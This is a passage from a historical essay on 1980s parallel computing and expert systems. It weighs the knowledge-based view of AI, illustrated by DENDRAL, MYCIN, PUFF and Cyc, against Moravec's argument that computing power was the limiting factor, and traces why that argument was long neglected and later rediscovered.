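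Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, thought intelligent programs would need about a thousand times more computing power to run in real time. DARPA expected single processors to become only 20 to 30 per cent faster each year. At 25 per cent, a thousandfold increase would take 31 years, which was a good reason to invest in parallel machines in 1983.

Besides the Connection Machine, the programme supported the Butterfly, in which up to 128 ordinary microprocessors ran separate programs and shared one memory. Its maker, BBN, had installed 19 of various sizes by March 1986. The programme also supported Carnegie Mellon's Warp, which passed data along a row of ten powerful cells and was good at processing images. Roland and Shiman conclude that these machines proved parallel computing could solve real problems. The machines were much less successful as a route to machine intelligence.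 The review *ARPA and SCI* calls the results of the whole programme mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature.

### Power and knowledge in the same experiment

*Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, by Haridi and Sundström, describes the project's goals as developing tools for knowledge processing and building parallel machines to run them fast enough. Strategic Computing also combined the two, so neither programme tested computing power alone. If a system failed, the cause might be slow hardware, missing rules or an unsuitable way of representing knowledge. If it succeeded, those who emphasised knowledge and those who emphasised computing power could both take the credit.

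The self-play experiments with the chess machine Belle avoided this problem because the two sides differed only in how deeply they searched. A similar test of Strategic Computing would have run one vision program at several speeds, allowing it as much time as it needed at the slowest, and counted its mistakes. If the program still misclassified shadows as rocks with unlimited time, a faster computer would not have fixed the error. ICOT's comparisons between one processor and many measured how much faster a program ran, not whether its answers improved.

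The machines were also too slow to test whether matching the brain's computing power would be enough for intelligence. DARPA's plan called for special-purpose machines that could do a trillion arithmetic operations a second by 1992. In 1987 Squires was still drafting plans for a computer of that speed. Moravec's estimates for the whole brain were 10 to 40 times as high, so the disappointing results of the 1980s do not refute the idea.

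### Hardware, programming, prices and methods

Some projects failed because of their hardware. BBN's Monarch, a successor to the Butterfly, needed several new kinds of chip at once. It ran over budget, and the company abandoned it in 1989. ILLIAC IV, an earlier parallel computer, had also combined too many untried parts, and it achieved about a twentieth of its intended speed. But the CM-1 arrived early and ICOT's machines reached their target, so faulty hardware cannot explain why they brought so little progress in AI.

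Programming was a more general difficulty. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *N* processors divide the rest perfectly, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 0.25 per cent of a program's work must run sequentially, 1,000 processors can make the program at most 286 times faster. The CM-1's 65,536 processors can make it at most 100 times faster if the sequential share is 1 per cent. Programmers therefore had to redesign almost all of a program before they gained much speed. Roland and Shiman report that many Connection Machines seem to have stood idle in laboratories for lack of software.

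Ordinary computers meanwhile improved much faster than the 25 per cent a year DARPA had expected. That rate was about right for the decade then ending, but prices fell much faster after 1985. Ordinary computing became about 400 times cheaper during the ten years of the Fifth Generation project by Nordhaus's trends, and about 20 times cheaper even at the slower rate in other studies. At either rate, customers who waited got much of what ICOT's parallel machines offered and could keep their old programs.

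Special hardware can be worth building even while ordinary processors improve, as Belle was for chess. But Belle's designers already had a complete method and only had to make it faster. A laboratory that spends five years building a machine for an unfinished method may find that the method has changed or that a cheap workstation has caught up. The Butterfly's makers reduced the second risk by using standard microprocessors, which they could replace with newer ones.

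A lack of methods probably held back AI on these machines more than anything else. Like AI researchers, people who simulated fluids had to learn an unfamiliar style of programming and could have waited for cheaper computers, but they found the Connection Machine useful because they had equations for it to solve. The comparison is imperfect because fluid flow divides evenly among identical processors and common-sense reasoning may not. Still, it fits McCarthy's objection to Moravec that nobody yet had brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

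Like the CM-1, the graphics processors on which AI now depends apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. They mostly run neural networks that learn from examples, whereas Hillis designed the CM-1 to search facts that people entered, and ICOT built its machines to prove theorems from rules.

Thinking Machines itself moved towards scientific computing. DARPA had kept arithmetic with fractions out of the company's first model, partly to avoid annoying the makers of conventional supercomputers. Squires later made a trillion such operations a second his main goal, which the company also pursued. Its sales reached $92 million in 1992, but it filed for bankruptcy protection two years later. Roland and Shiman mention competition, extravagant spending and the difficulty of programming the machines among the possible reasons.

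## The case that knowledge matters more than computing power

Advocates of knowledge-based AI argued that AI programs mainly needed more knowledge, while other researchers built parallel machines to make the programs faster. In the early 1970s Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert described two ways to improve a program that reasons from a store of facts. The power strategy is to look for a general increase in computational power that helps equally with any subject, and the knowledge strategy is to look for better ways "to express, recognize, and use diverse and particular forms of knowledge". Minsky and Papert admitted that nobody held either position in its extreme form.

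Their "power" is broader than Moravec's raw power. It includes new kinds of computers and better general methods of search and logical deduction. The failure of a general theorem-proving program therefore counted against the power strategy, even if the fault lay in the program's software.

In 1977 Goldstein and Papert wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that AI had shifted from the first strategy to the second. They cited a decade of experience with programs that relied on uniform search or logic and were "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems with many facts. They also gave the example of "John tickled the girl with the feather", in which John probably used the feather. If the sentence ends "with the funny nose", the nose belongs to the girl. Grammar allows both readings of each sentence. A faster computer would find the two readings sooner, but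 it could not choose between them without knowing what people use for tickling.

Goldstein and Papert also argued from child development. Following the psychologist Jean Piaget, they held that a young child already has the necessary "hardware" and becomes more intelligent by acquiring knowledge. But if Moravec's estimate was right, the child starts with the equivalent of about a million KA PDP-10s. Child development shows how much knowledge adds once the hardware is in place, but leaves open whether one PDP-10 would be enough.

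Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of expert systems that "in the knowledge is the power". He hypothesized that a program's ability comes mainly from a specialist's knowledge, and only secondarily from its method of inference. One of his reasons was that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist too, which suggests that expertise doesn't come from a general skill at reasoning. He was arguing more against clever general methods than against fast computers.

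Ten years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) promoted the hypothesis to the Knowledge Principle. This principle is that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They counted a field's methods, representations and heuristics as knowledge, along with its facts. This broad definition makes the principle hard to refute, because almost any improvement a programmer makes for a particular task counts in its favour.

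They argue that on tasks subject to the combinatorial explosion, a faster or more parallel machine only divides the time by a constant, whereas knowledge "may chip at the exponent".

### DENDRAL and the missing measurement

The main example was DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began at Stanford in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules. A chemist gives it a molecule's formula, which lists how many atoms of each kind it contains. The chemist also supplies readings from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and measures the fragments. The same atoms can usually join in many ways, so DENDRAL first uses the readings to narrow down which groups of atoms are present. It then generates all the structures that fit, predicts the readings each would produce and ranks the structures by how well the predictions match the actual readings.

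Lenat and Feigenbaum reported how many possible structures remained for a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogens and one nitrogen as the program used more knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | – |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 2.9 times |
| Rules of thumb about mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11.5 times |
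| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 times |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance | 1 | 1.07 million times |

They wrote that by 1995 someone might be able to speed up a blind search by the same factor using 43 million processors. Even in 1965, a programmer could get the result by talking to chemists.

The table overstates how much the chemists' rules contributed. Nearly all the reduction came in the last step, which used nuclear magnetic resonance, a second way of measuring the sample. The rules for interpreting those measurements are useless without the measurements. Feigenbaum described the step as adding both data and knowledge in his account of what is evidently the same problem. (He gave the molecule 45 hydrogens, but 20 carbons and one nitrogen can hold at most 43.) The example still counts against raw power, because no amount of computing could have supplied the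 measurements.

Newell pointed out that combinatorial search was also central to DENDRAL, and Feigenbaum reported that no human could match its structure generator at listing the possibilities. But when DENDRAL interpreted instrument readings, it rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had given it specialised rules. On those families it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts. This difference between families is better evidence for the Knowledge Principle than the shrinking list, because the program had the same generator in every case.

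### One rule and a thousandfold speed-up

MYCIN, another Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its designers reviewed the project in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of a book about their experiments. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms, and a doctor might reasonably treat a patient for the six most likely ones. The number of different sets of six is:

(120 × 119 × 118 × 117 × 116 × 115) ÷ 720 = 3,652,745,460

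Suppose a program had to examine every set, and a KA PDP-10 could examine a thousand sets a second. If an expert supplies one rule, that only 20 of the 120 organisms could produce a particular laboratory result, 38,760 sets remain.

| Computer | Rule | Sets to examine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA PDP-10 | no | 3.65 billion | 42 days |
| 1,000 times as fast | no | 3.65 billion | 61 minutes |
| KA PDP-10 | yes | 38,760 | 39 seconds |

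In those 39 seconds the faster computer would examine about 39 million sets, roughly 1 per cent of the number that the rule removes. The rule removes so many because it cuts the choice of organisms for each place in the set to a sixth, and these reductions multiply. But like any heuristic, the rule may be wrong, and then only the faster computer will find the right set.

MYCIN collected evidence about the organisms one at a time rather than searching through sets of them, and its designers noted that it could have gone down the list. That reduces 3.65 billion sets to 120 questions, a far larger reduction than the imaginary rule provides. Lenat and Feigenbaum could count this choice of representation as knowledge, but it could equally be considered a good general method of diagnosis.

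### MYCIN's prescriptions

MYCIN had about 450 rules. One applied when a blood culture contained rod-shaped bacteria that did not hold a certain stain and the patient had weakened defences. It concluded, with a certainty of 0.6, that the organism was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN's method of inference was about as simple as such a method can be. To test a conclusion, it tried every relevant rule that could establish it, and tested the conditions of those rules in the same way. When it ran out of rules, it prompted the doctor for the information.

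*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of people. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions, one from MYCIN, five from Stanford specialists, three from less senior people and one from the doctors who had originally treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing that some came from a computer.

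| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges approved | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Original doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN led the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, which is far too small a lead over ten cases to show that it was better. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected that treatment because they wanted to add a second drug. The study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for this kind of patient, which was remarkable for a program with a few hundred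 rules and a simple way of applying them.

It does not separate the contribution of the rules from that of the program that applied them. PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease, comes closer. Feigenbaum's group took MYCIN and replaced its rules about infections with 55 rules from a lung specialist. On 150 cases that the group had not used to develop the rules, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, though the higher figures may depend on counting a difference of one degree of severity as agreement. The reasoning program was essentially the same as MYCIN's, so PUFF's competence in a new field must have come mostly from its rules.

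DENDRAL and MYCIN both ran on a shared Stanford computing facility, and MYCIN used operating systems written for the PDP-10 family. Expert performance in their fields therefore did not require computers nearly as powerful as Moravec wanted.

### Tasks that experts could put into words

These programs were a long way from general intelligence. MYCIN's designers wrote that they had chosen its task carefully to make success more likely. The vocabulary was small, the program could take several seconds to reason, experts worked nearby, and a case could have more than one acceptable answer. Programs built on MYCIN's framework typically handled 20 to 100 items of data per case, whereas the eye, by Moravec's figures, delivers ten million pixels a second.

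People had also done the perceptual part of MYCIN's work before the consultation began. Someone looked at the bacteria through a microscope, recognised them as rods and reported the result, which the doctor typed in. A rule that mentions rods doesn't help a computer recognise one in a picture.

Feigenbaum believed that experts know more than they realise, and that a patient interviewer can uncover much of this knowledge. The expert system PUFF supports this view for lung disease. But people recognise shapes and follow speech with hardly any awareness of how they do it, so interviews are a much less promising source of rules for those tasks.

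Lenat and Feigenbaum listed perception and movement among the tasks for which their principle might be inapplicable or even harmful. They planned to describe such activities in enough detail for a program to understand people who perform them. Such a program might work out that a man who shuts his eyes will probably miss a ball, but it could not catch one. Moravec's best argument for more computing power came from vision, so evidence from medicine and chemistry does little to refute it.

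One of Feigenbaum's examples does involve signals. He and his colleague Penny Nii designed SU/X, which identified and located moving objects from sensor data in a classified application. It used its model of the situation to predict what the sensors would pick up next, which limited the number of interpretations it had to consider. Feigenbaum wrote that the explosion of possibilities otherwise drove signal engineers to look for "the largest possible number-cruncher". SU/X reached an expert level, but only on simulated signals, and its input was already a description of lines in a spectrum. This suggests that knowledge can reduce the computing needed for perception, but it doesn't show how much computing a program would still need if it started from raw data.

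### Brittleness and the cost of rules

Expert systems are brittle, meaning they perform well within their field but fail abruptly outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. In a real case, McCarthy told MYCIN that a culture had come from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and MYCIN accepted this. People also make mistakes at the edge of their expertise, but they can fall back on general knowledge, such as knowing that men do not get pregnant.

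Combining many expert systems does not solve the problem, because each one simplifies the world in its own way. A program that schedules work in a factory may record only whether a milling machine is available. If somebody drills a hole through the machine's base, a person can see that the base will still hold large parts but that small ones may fall through. The program cannot work this out because it has no description of the base.

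Expert systems succeeded commercially despite their brittleness. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted more than a thousand profitable ones by 1987. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned that the names "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped create unrealistic expectations. They compared these expectations with actual projects and offered guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

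Rules also took a long time to write. Feigenbaum called acquiring knowledge "the bottleneck problem". PUFF was one of his quickest projects, yet its 55 rules took up to 50 hours with the specialist and ten weeks of engineers' work, or about eight hours per rule at 40 hours a week. MYCIN's designers tried to let doctors enter rules without an engineer's help, but reported that this had mostly failed.

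A computer could sometimes find the rules itself. META-DENDRAL, a companion to DENDRAL, searched through possible rules for those that best explained the mass spectra of known molecules. For one family of complex molecules, it found rules that chemists had not fully worked out, and experts judged the rules excellent. This weakens the contrast between relying on knowledge and relying on computing power, because META-DENDRAL used search to produce knowledge. With a faster computer, it could have tried more rules on more data.

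### Cyc

Lenat proposed to overcome brittleness by giving a computer the general knowledge that expert systems lacked. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd described a plan to build a large store of facts and heuristics about the real world over the following decade. They hoped the store would also make new knowledge easier to add.

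His team went through encyclopaedia articles one sentence at a time. They were less interested in the facts in the articles than in what the writers had assumed every reader knew. If an article explains that a furnace consumes coke to turn ore into metal, a reader can infer that the coke and the ore are worth less than the metal. The team entered this and then a more general version, that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them.

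Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that just under a million "frames", or structured descriptions of concepts, would make a significant difference. They reached similar totals in several ways. The Cyc project's estimate was 30,000 articles times 30 frames each, or 900,000. Minsky assumed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which gives about 800,000. Neither figure is a measurement of what people know, and Lenat and Feigenbaum said that the way to find out was to build the system.

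Lenat and his colleagues expected the work to take 200 person-years, $50 million and about a decade. The labour is a fifteenth of what Turing's plan to write a billion digits of program by hand would have needed. It allows about 25 minutes for each frame, while PUFF's rules had taken eight hours each. Lenat hoped to save time by copying an existing frame and editing it. They expected that once the store was large enough, the program would learn faster by reading, and later by making its own discoveries.

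Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that about 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written statements about them. The work went five times more slowly than planned if each concept corresponds to a frame, or twice as fast as planned if each statement does. People still had to keep writing statements by hand. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes 35 years of "painstakingly" formulating rules, which by then numbered in the tens of millions.

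Lenat and Feigenbaum underestimated the task of writing down general knowledge by hand and ruled out learning too soon. They wrote that learning would not be an effective way to build the initial store of knowledge, and they included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of vain hopes. Today's language models are very large neural networks that acquire general knowledge from text, using an enormous amount of computing. They support the view that a program needs broad knowledge, but not that writing it down by hand is the quickest way to supply it.

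### What the knowledge view asked of hardware

All of these authors thought that hardware mattered, and none went as far as McCarthy, who believed that existing computers might be enough for human-level intelligence. Goldstein and Papert wanted more speed and memory, especially for vision and speech, but denied that hardware was the fundamental difficulty. Feigenbaum's 1977 list of problems facing builders of expert systems begins with the lack of suitable computers. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, partly because such computers were expensive, but also because its knowledge had gaps and they had to answer 50 or 60 questions in each consultation.

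Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that speed alone might be enough where the goal is fixed, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech as fast as people talk. They expected speed to help less and less with harder problems. They also doubted that parallel machines would help much with difficult technical work, because the results of one round of experiments determine what to try next. They wrote that a million people looking for a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second. This is a fair point about dividing up work, but it does not apply to a single processor that completes every step sooner.

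Their best evidence that knowledge should come first was Lenat's experience with Eurisko, which ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. He had expected computing time to be its final limit, but he concluded that the program knew too little about the world to keep learning. This was his own diagnosis, and he did not test it by running Eurisko on a faster computer.

The Cyc plan nevertheless implied a need for larger machines. If each of a million frames took only a thousand bits, the system would need a billion bits of storage. Turing had allowed the same amount for the imitation game, and it was more than 100 times the main memory of a KA PDP-10. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries allow a trillion inferences from pairs of them. If each inference took a thousand instructions, a KA would need 32 years to try them all. They put off the problem of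 finding the relevant entries quickly, and expected to solve it by adding more knowledge. Hillis had designed the Connection Machine to solve this problem.

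## Why the hardware claims drew little attention

Advocates of knowledge-based AI often asked for better computers, and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme paid for several new designs. But few researchers took up the stronger claim that computers were about a million times too slow, or Moravec's view that closing the gap should come before theory. Moravec and Solomonoff gave nearly opposite explanations of what the field was doing instead.

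### Where the arguments appeared

Moravec's 1976 essay was a Stanford typescript. His colleagues knew of it, since he thanked several people for their help, including McCarthy and the vision researcher Tom Binford. McCarthy wrote down his doubts within weeks, but in a computer file rather than an article. In 1978 Moravec still listed the essay as a Stanford memo "to be published", available from him. He had begun a popular version in July 1976, and the science-fiction magazine *Analog* eventually printed it.

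Solomonoff's five-page paper appeared in June 1985 in a special issue on AI of *Human Systems Management*, but few AI researchers would have looked for new work in a management journal. His address was a post office box belonging to Oxbridge Research. According to his widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, this was a one-man company he had formed in 1970. He worked for most of his life without academic or industrial support, though Minsky was a close friend and he often visited MIT's AI laboratory.

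Solomonoff's paper also suggests that the earlier arguments had not spread far. He estimated the price of hardware with the computing power of a brain, as Moravec had done nine years before, but he cited neither Moravec nor Turing nor Good. His four references cover learning, scientific discovery and the organisation of the mind. This is indirect evidence of neglect, and counting citations in the period's AI textbooks and conference papers would be a better test.

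Turing's 1950 paper had many readers, but they mostly argued about the imitation game and his replies to objections. Its estimate of a billion bits takes up only a few sentences near the end. The paper's fame is therefore poor evidence that people took its hardware argument seriously.

### Moravec's explanations

In "Bombast", the last section of his 1976 essay, Moravec asked why so few people shared a view he found obvious. He wrote that many of the first AI researchers had suspected their machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. Computers had since improved tenfold every five years, but the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". He thought the field should have concluded that its machines were still far too small, but it had ignored that possibility.

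Moravec attributed the lack of attention partly to wishful thinking and to a feeling that nobody could do anything about the shortage of computing power. He recalled in 2004 that other people had found his estimate for the brain "horribly pessimistic". A million KA PDP-10s at $500,000 each would have cost $500 billion, more than the US federal government spent in 1976. Anyone who accepted his estimate but not his forecast of falling prices had to regard machine intelligence as hopelessly expensive. That gave researchers a motive for rejecting the estimate, but they may also have had good reasons. They could have accused Moravec of wishful thinking too, for expecting affordable hardware by 1986.

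Moravec also thought researchers feared that admitting the shortage would make AI look impractical and lose it funding. The fear was reasonable in 1976, since the Lighthill report had recently damaged the field in Britain. In the United States, Moravec wrote in 1998, military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and AI laboratories had to "beg for unaccustomed small grants". But he named nobody who had kept quiet for this reason. McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were good enough, so he seems to have believed it. By 1983 the incentive had reversed, because DARPA was using the shortage of computing power to argue for a bigger budget. But the head of its computing office wanted a thousandfold increase in power, which is easier to justify to a sponsor than a millionfold one.

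Moravec's last explanation was "scientific snobbery". He wrote that many influential researchers wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, and expected that building efficient machines would be trivial once they had found the laws of intelligence. He wondered where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. This is a fair description of McCarthy, who joked that AI needed Newtons and Einsteins. It does not fit Feigenbaum and the other builders of expert systems, who collected rules one field at a time and had little faith in general theories. They did not adopt Moravec's programme either, so the wish to make AI resemble physics cannot be the main reason the hardware claims were neglected.

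### Solomonoff's complaint about expert systems

Moravec thought in 1976 that AI researchers had too much respect for theory. Solomonoff thought in 1985 that too few people were working on theory, partly because the commercial success of expert systems had drawn good students into industry. Both could be right, because they had different theories in mind. Moravec was thinking of McCarthy's, which was based on logic, whereas Solomonoff wanted a theory based on probability that would explain how machines learn from data.

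Probability was unpopular in AI at the time. According to the programme of a 1985 workshop, quoted by Grace Solomonoff, everyone except Judea Pearl on a panel at the previous year's main American AI conference had agreed that probability was either misguided or inadequate for representing uncertainty. Researchers who used probability were so annoyed that they organised the workshop. Ray Solomonoff, who gave a paper there, called it a "guerrilla workshop". He was therefore already defending an unpopular position when his forecast of machine intelligence appeared that same year.

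Graduates' departure for industry explains a shortage of theorists, and Solomonoff thought theory was the main bottleneck. It explains the lack of interest in hardware less well, though the two are indirectly connected. MYCIN, running on an ordinary shared computer, had prescribed about as well as specialists, so graduates who left to build similar programs had no pressing need for a machine a million times as powerful.

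Solomonoff saw a limit to this success. He wrote that expert systems imitate conscious reasoning, while many of the more interesting human activities are mainly unconscious. If the unconscious mind works differently, adding more expert systems would not reproduce it, even on the very large, very fast computer that Japan was planning.

### One MIPS for thirty years

Researchers may also have ignored the hardware argument because they could not act on it. Time-sharing left each user with about a tenth of a KA. More broadly, Moravec wrote in a 1998 paper that general computer power had grown a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program had stayed near 1 MIPS. The table combines the typical machines he listed with prices from that paper and his book of the same year.

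| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a supercomputer of the 1990s | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

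On this account, AI laboratories used falling prices to buy more computers rather than faster ones. Stanford did get a somewhat faster machine, a KL PDP-10, in the late 1970s, but only as a gift from the manufacturer after the laboratory had helped design it.

Moravec listed typical models rather than the machines particular laboratories owned or bought, so confirming his claim would require their inventories and purchase records. McCallum's ratings and Gabriel's tests, given earlier, allow a partial check. McCallum rated the VAX at five times the speed of a KA and the KL at seven times, so speeds were not quite constant. Memory grew more, about thirtyfold from the KA to the largest Symbolics Lisp machines.

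The change in how many people shared a computer matters most. A person with a tenth of a KA had the equivalent of 0.02 of a VAX. Someone who shared a VAX with nine others had five times as much. Someone with their own Lisp machine, which ran Gabriel's first test about 1.4 times as fast as a VAX, had roughly 70 times as much as the KA user. Computing became about 54 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985 by Nordhaus's trends, so the Lisp machine's owner had received the full benefit of falling prices. These comparisons are rough, but Moravec's freeze seems about right for people who shared ordinary computers and wrong for those who had a Lisp machine to themselves. Purchase records would show how many researchers were in each group.

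In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the best one available. If it was the best, he wrote, Moravec had to account for the Connection Machines that AI researchers used before 1990. Moravec replied that a few AI laboratories had received CM-2s with 4,096 processors but hardly used them. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on one. The processors spent so much time passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. An inventory of AI laboratories' computers could therefore also mislead by including powerful machines that did AI little good.

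Moravec told Hanson that money was the major reason AI had so little computing power. The few million dollars spent on AI computers over the decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. McCarthy believed that more power was unnecessary, and generations of students had picked up this belief, but Moravec considered it a minor reason.

He may have underestimated what a few well-equipped laboratories could have gained. He calculated that concentrating equipment a hundredfold would put a laboratory seven years ahead, which assumes that prices halve every year, as they were doing in 1998. Nordhaus's trends give a halving time of 1.9 to 3.2 years between 1965 and 1985, so the same concentration would have put those laboratories 13 to 21 years ahead.

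Hanson also suggested a simpler reason for the neglect. Moravec's best examples came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they could see that computing power was the limit there, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec's argument may have been correct but not relevant to their work. This explanation doesn't assume wishful thinking or fear, and it fits the fact that Moravec came to his view by waiting for a computer to process pictures.

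Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" by trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. The unconscious part, he wrote, needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would help gather that knowledge faster. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he thought computing power determined the pace of progress in 1998.

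### An argument without a program

A less flattering explanation is that the hardware claims gave researchers very little to do. A researcher persuaded by Moravec in 1976 could try to build a parallel computer, ask for a lot of money or wait for computer prices to fall. McCarthy had said that most AI problems had no known brute-force solution, and Moravec had not produced one. By contrast, the team behind PUFF had a working medical program after ten weeks of engineering.

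If the argument were completely right, waiting might even have been the best plan. In a simple model of Moravec's, the price of computing halves every year. After 20 years, a thousand researchers who start with 100 MIPS each would have the 100 million MIPS that Moravec thought necessary, and ten researchers with supercomputers would have it after 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that if a larger workforce were no less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

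Moravec's point about luck is sensible, but it implies that the number of people trying things also limits progress. It also implies that researchers who spent the 1970s and 1980s developing methods on small machines deserve some credit.

Moravec did not press his case very hard either. Hanson complained that the 1998 article read like a chapter of a popular book and did not deal with obvious objections. Moravec agreed that this was his style even in technical papers, and said he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them".

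The lack of a method explains the neglect better than failed forecasts do, because it applied from the beginning. The failure of his 1986 forecast probably made later readers more sceptical, but it cannot explain why people paid little attention in the ten years before. Solomonoff's dates were too distant to fail before 1988. Together with Hanson's point about the problems researchers chose, the lack of a method accounts for most of the neglect without any guesses about their motives.

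### The rediscovery

The argument stayed outside the main AI journals for some time. Moravec's 1998 restatement appeared in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Forecasters kept using his figures. Grace (2015) found that recent hardware prices were in line with his earlier projections. Grace also compared his estimate for the brain with an estimate 10,000 times as high, which put simulating the brain's network of firing neurons at 10^18 operations a second.

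By then, machine-learning researchers were getting better results by training larger systems. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, machine-learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, traced this idea to Moravec's 1976 essay and called it the "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie had spent months designing specialised methods for computer vision, and in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computing power beat them. He says this changed his mind before he found Moravec's essay, so in his case, at least, the old argument became interesting after a working method had persuaded him.

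Albanie's lively account helped bring the essay to new readers, but it differs from the original in several places.

| Albanie's account | Moravec's 1976 text |
|---|---|
| The field hid the shortage "for fear of reduced funding" | The fear is there but the quoted words are not; Moravec wrote "resulting in reduced funding" |
| Intelligence evolved in at least four separate lineages | Two major branches and "several offshoots" |
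| An octopus unscrews a bottle to get a lobster | It pulls a cork from a fishbowl; a second film shows a screw top |
| Engineers before the Wright brothers built flapping machines | No flapping machines; the examples are steam-powered and human-powered aircraft |
| The PDP-10 was more than a million times slower than the optic nerve | 1.6 million times, which Moravec then reduced to 100,000 |
| Intelligence is "a story about processing power" | Processing power is "an essential ingredient" that others had left out |

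The flapping machines affect the argument because they failed through bad design, while Moravec chose aircraft that had too little power for their weight. The octopus and the number of lineages do not affect it. Leaving out the reduction to 100,000 makes the vision result look 16 times as large, although Moravec's separate calculation from the number of neurons also gave a factor of about a million.

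Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and his claim about brute-force solutions implied that a big enough computer would be sufficient for most AI problems. But he did not rely on power alone, since he also expected people to refine their theories by experimenting with faster machines.

Nine days after Albanie's essay, New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reprinted most of his account of Moravec, including the inexact quotation about funding. The blog's author agreed that AI needs enough computing power but said this is not sufficient, because large language models are "a limited architecture". This objection applies more strongly to Albanie's summary than to Moravec's practical advice, which was to get more computing power in order to find better programs sooner.
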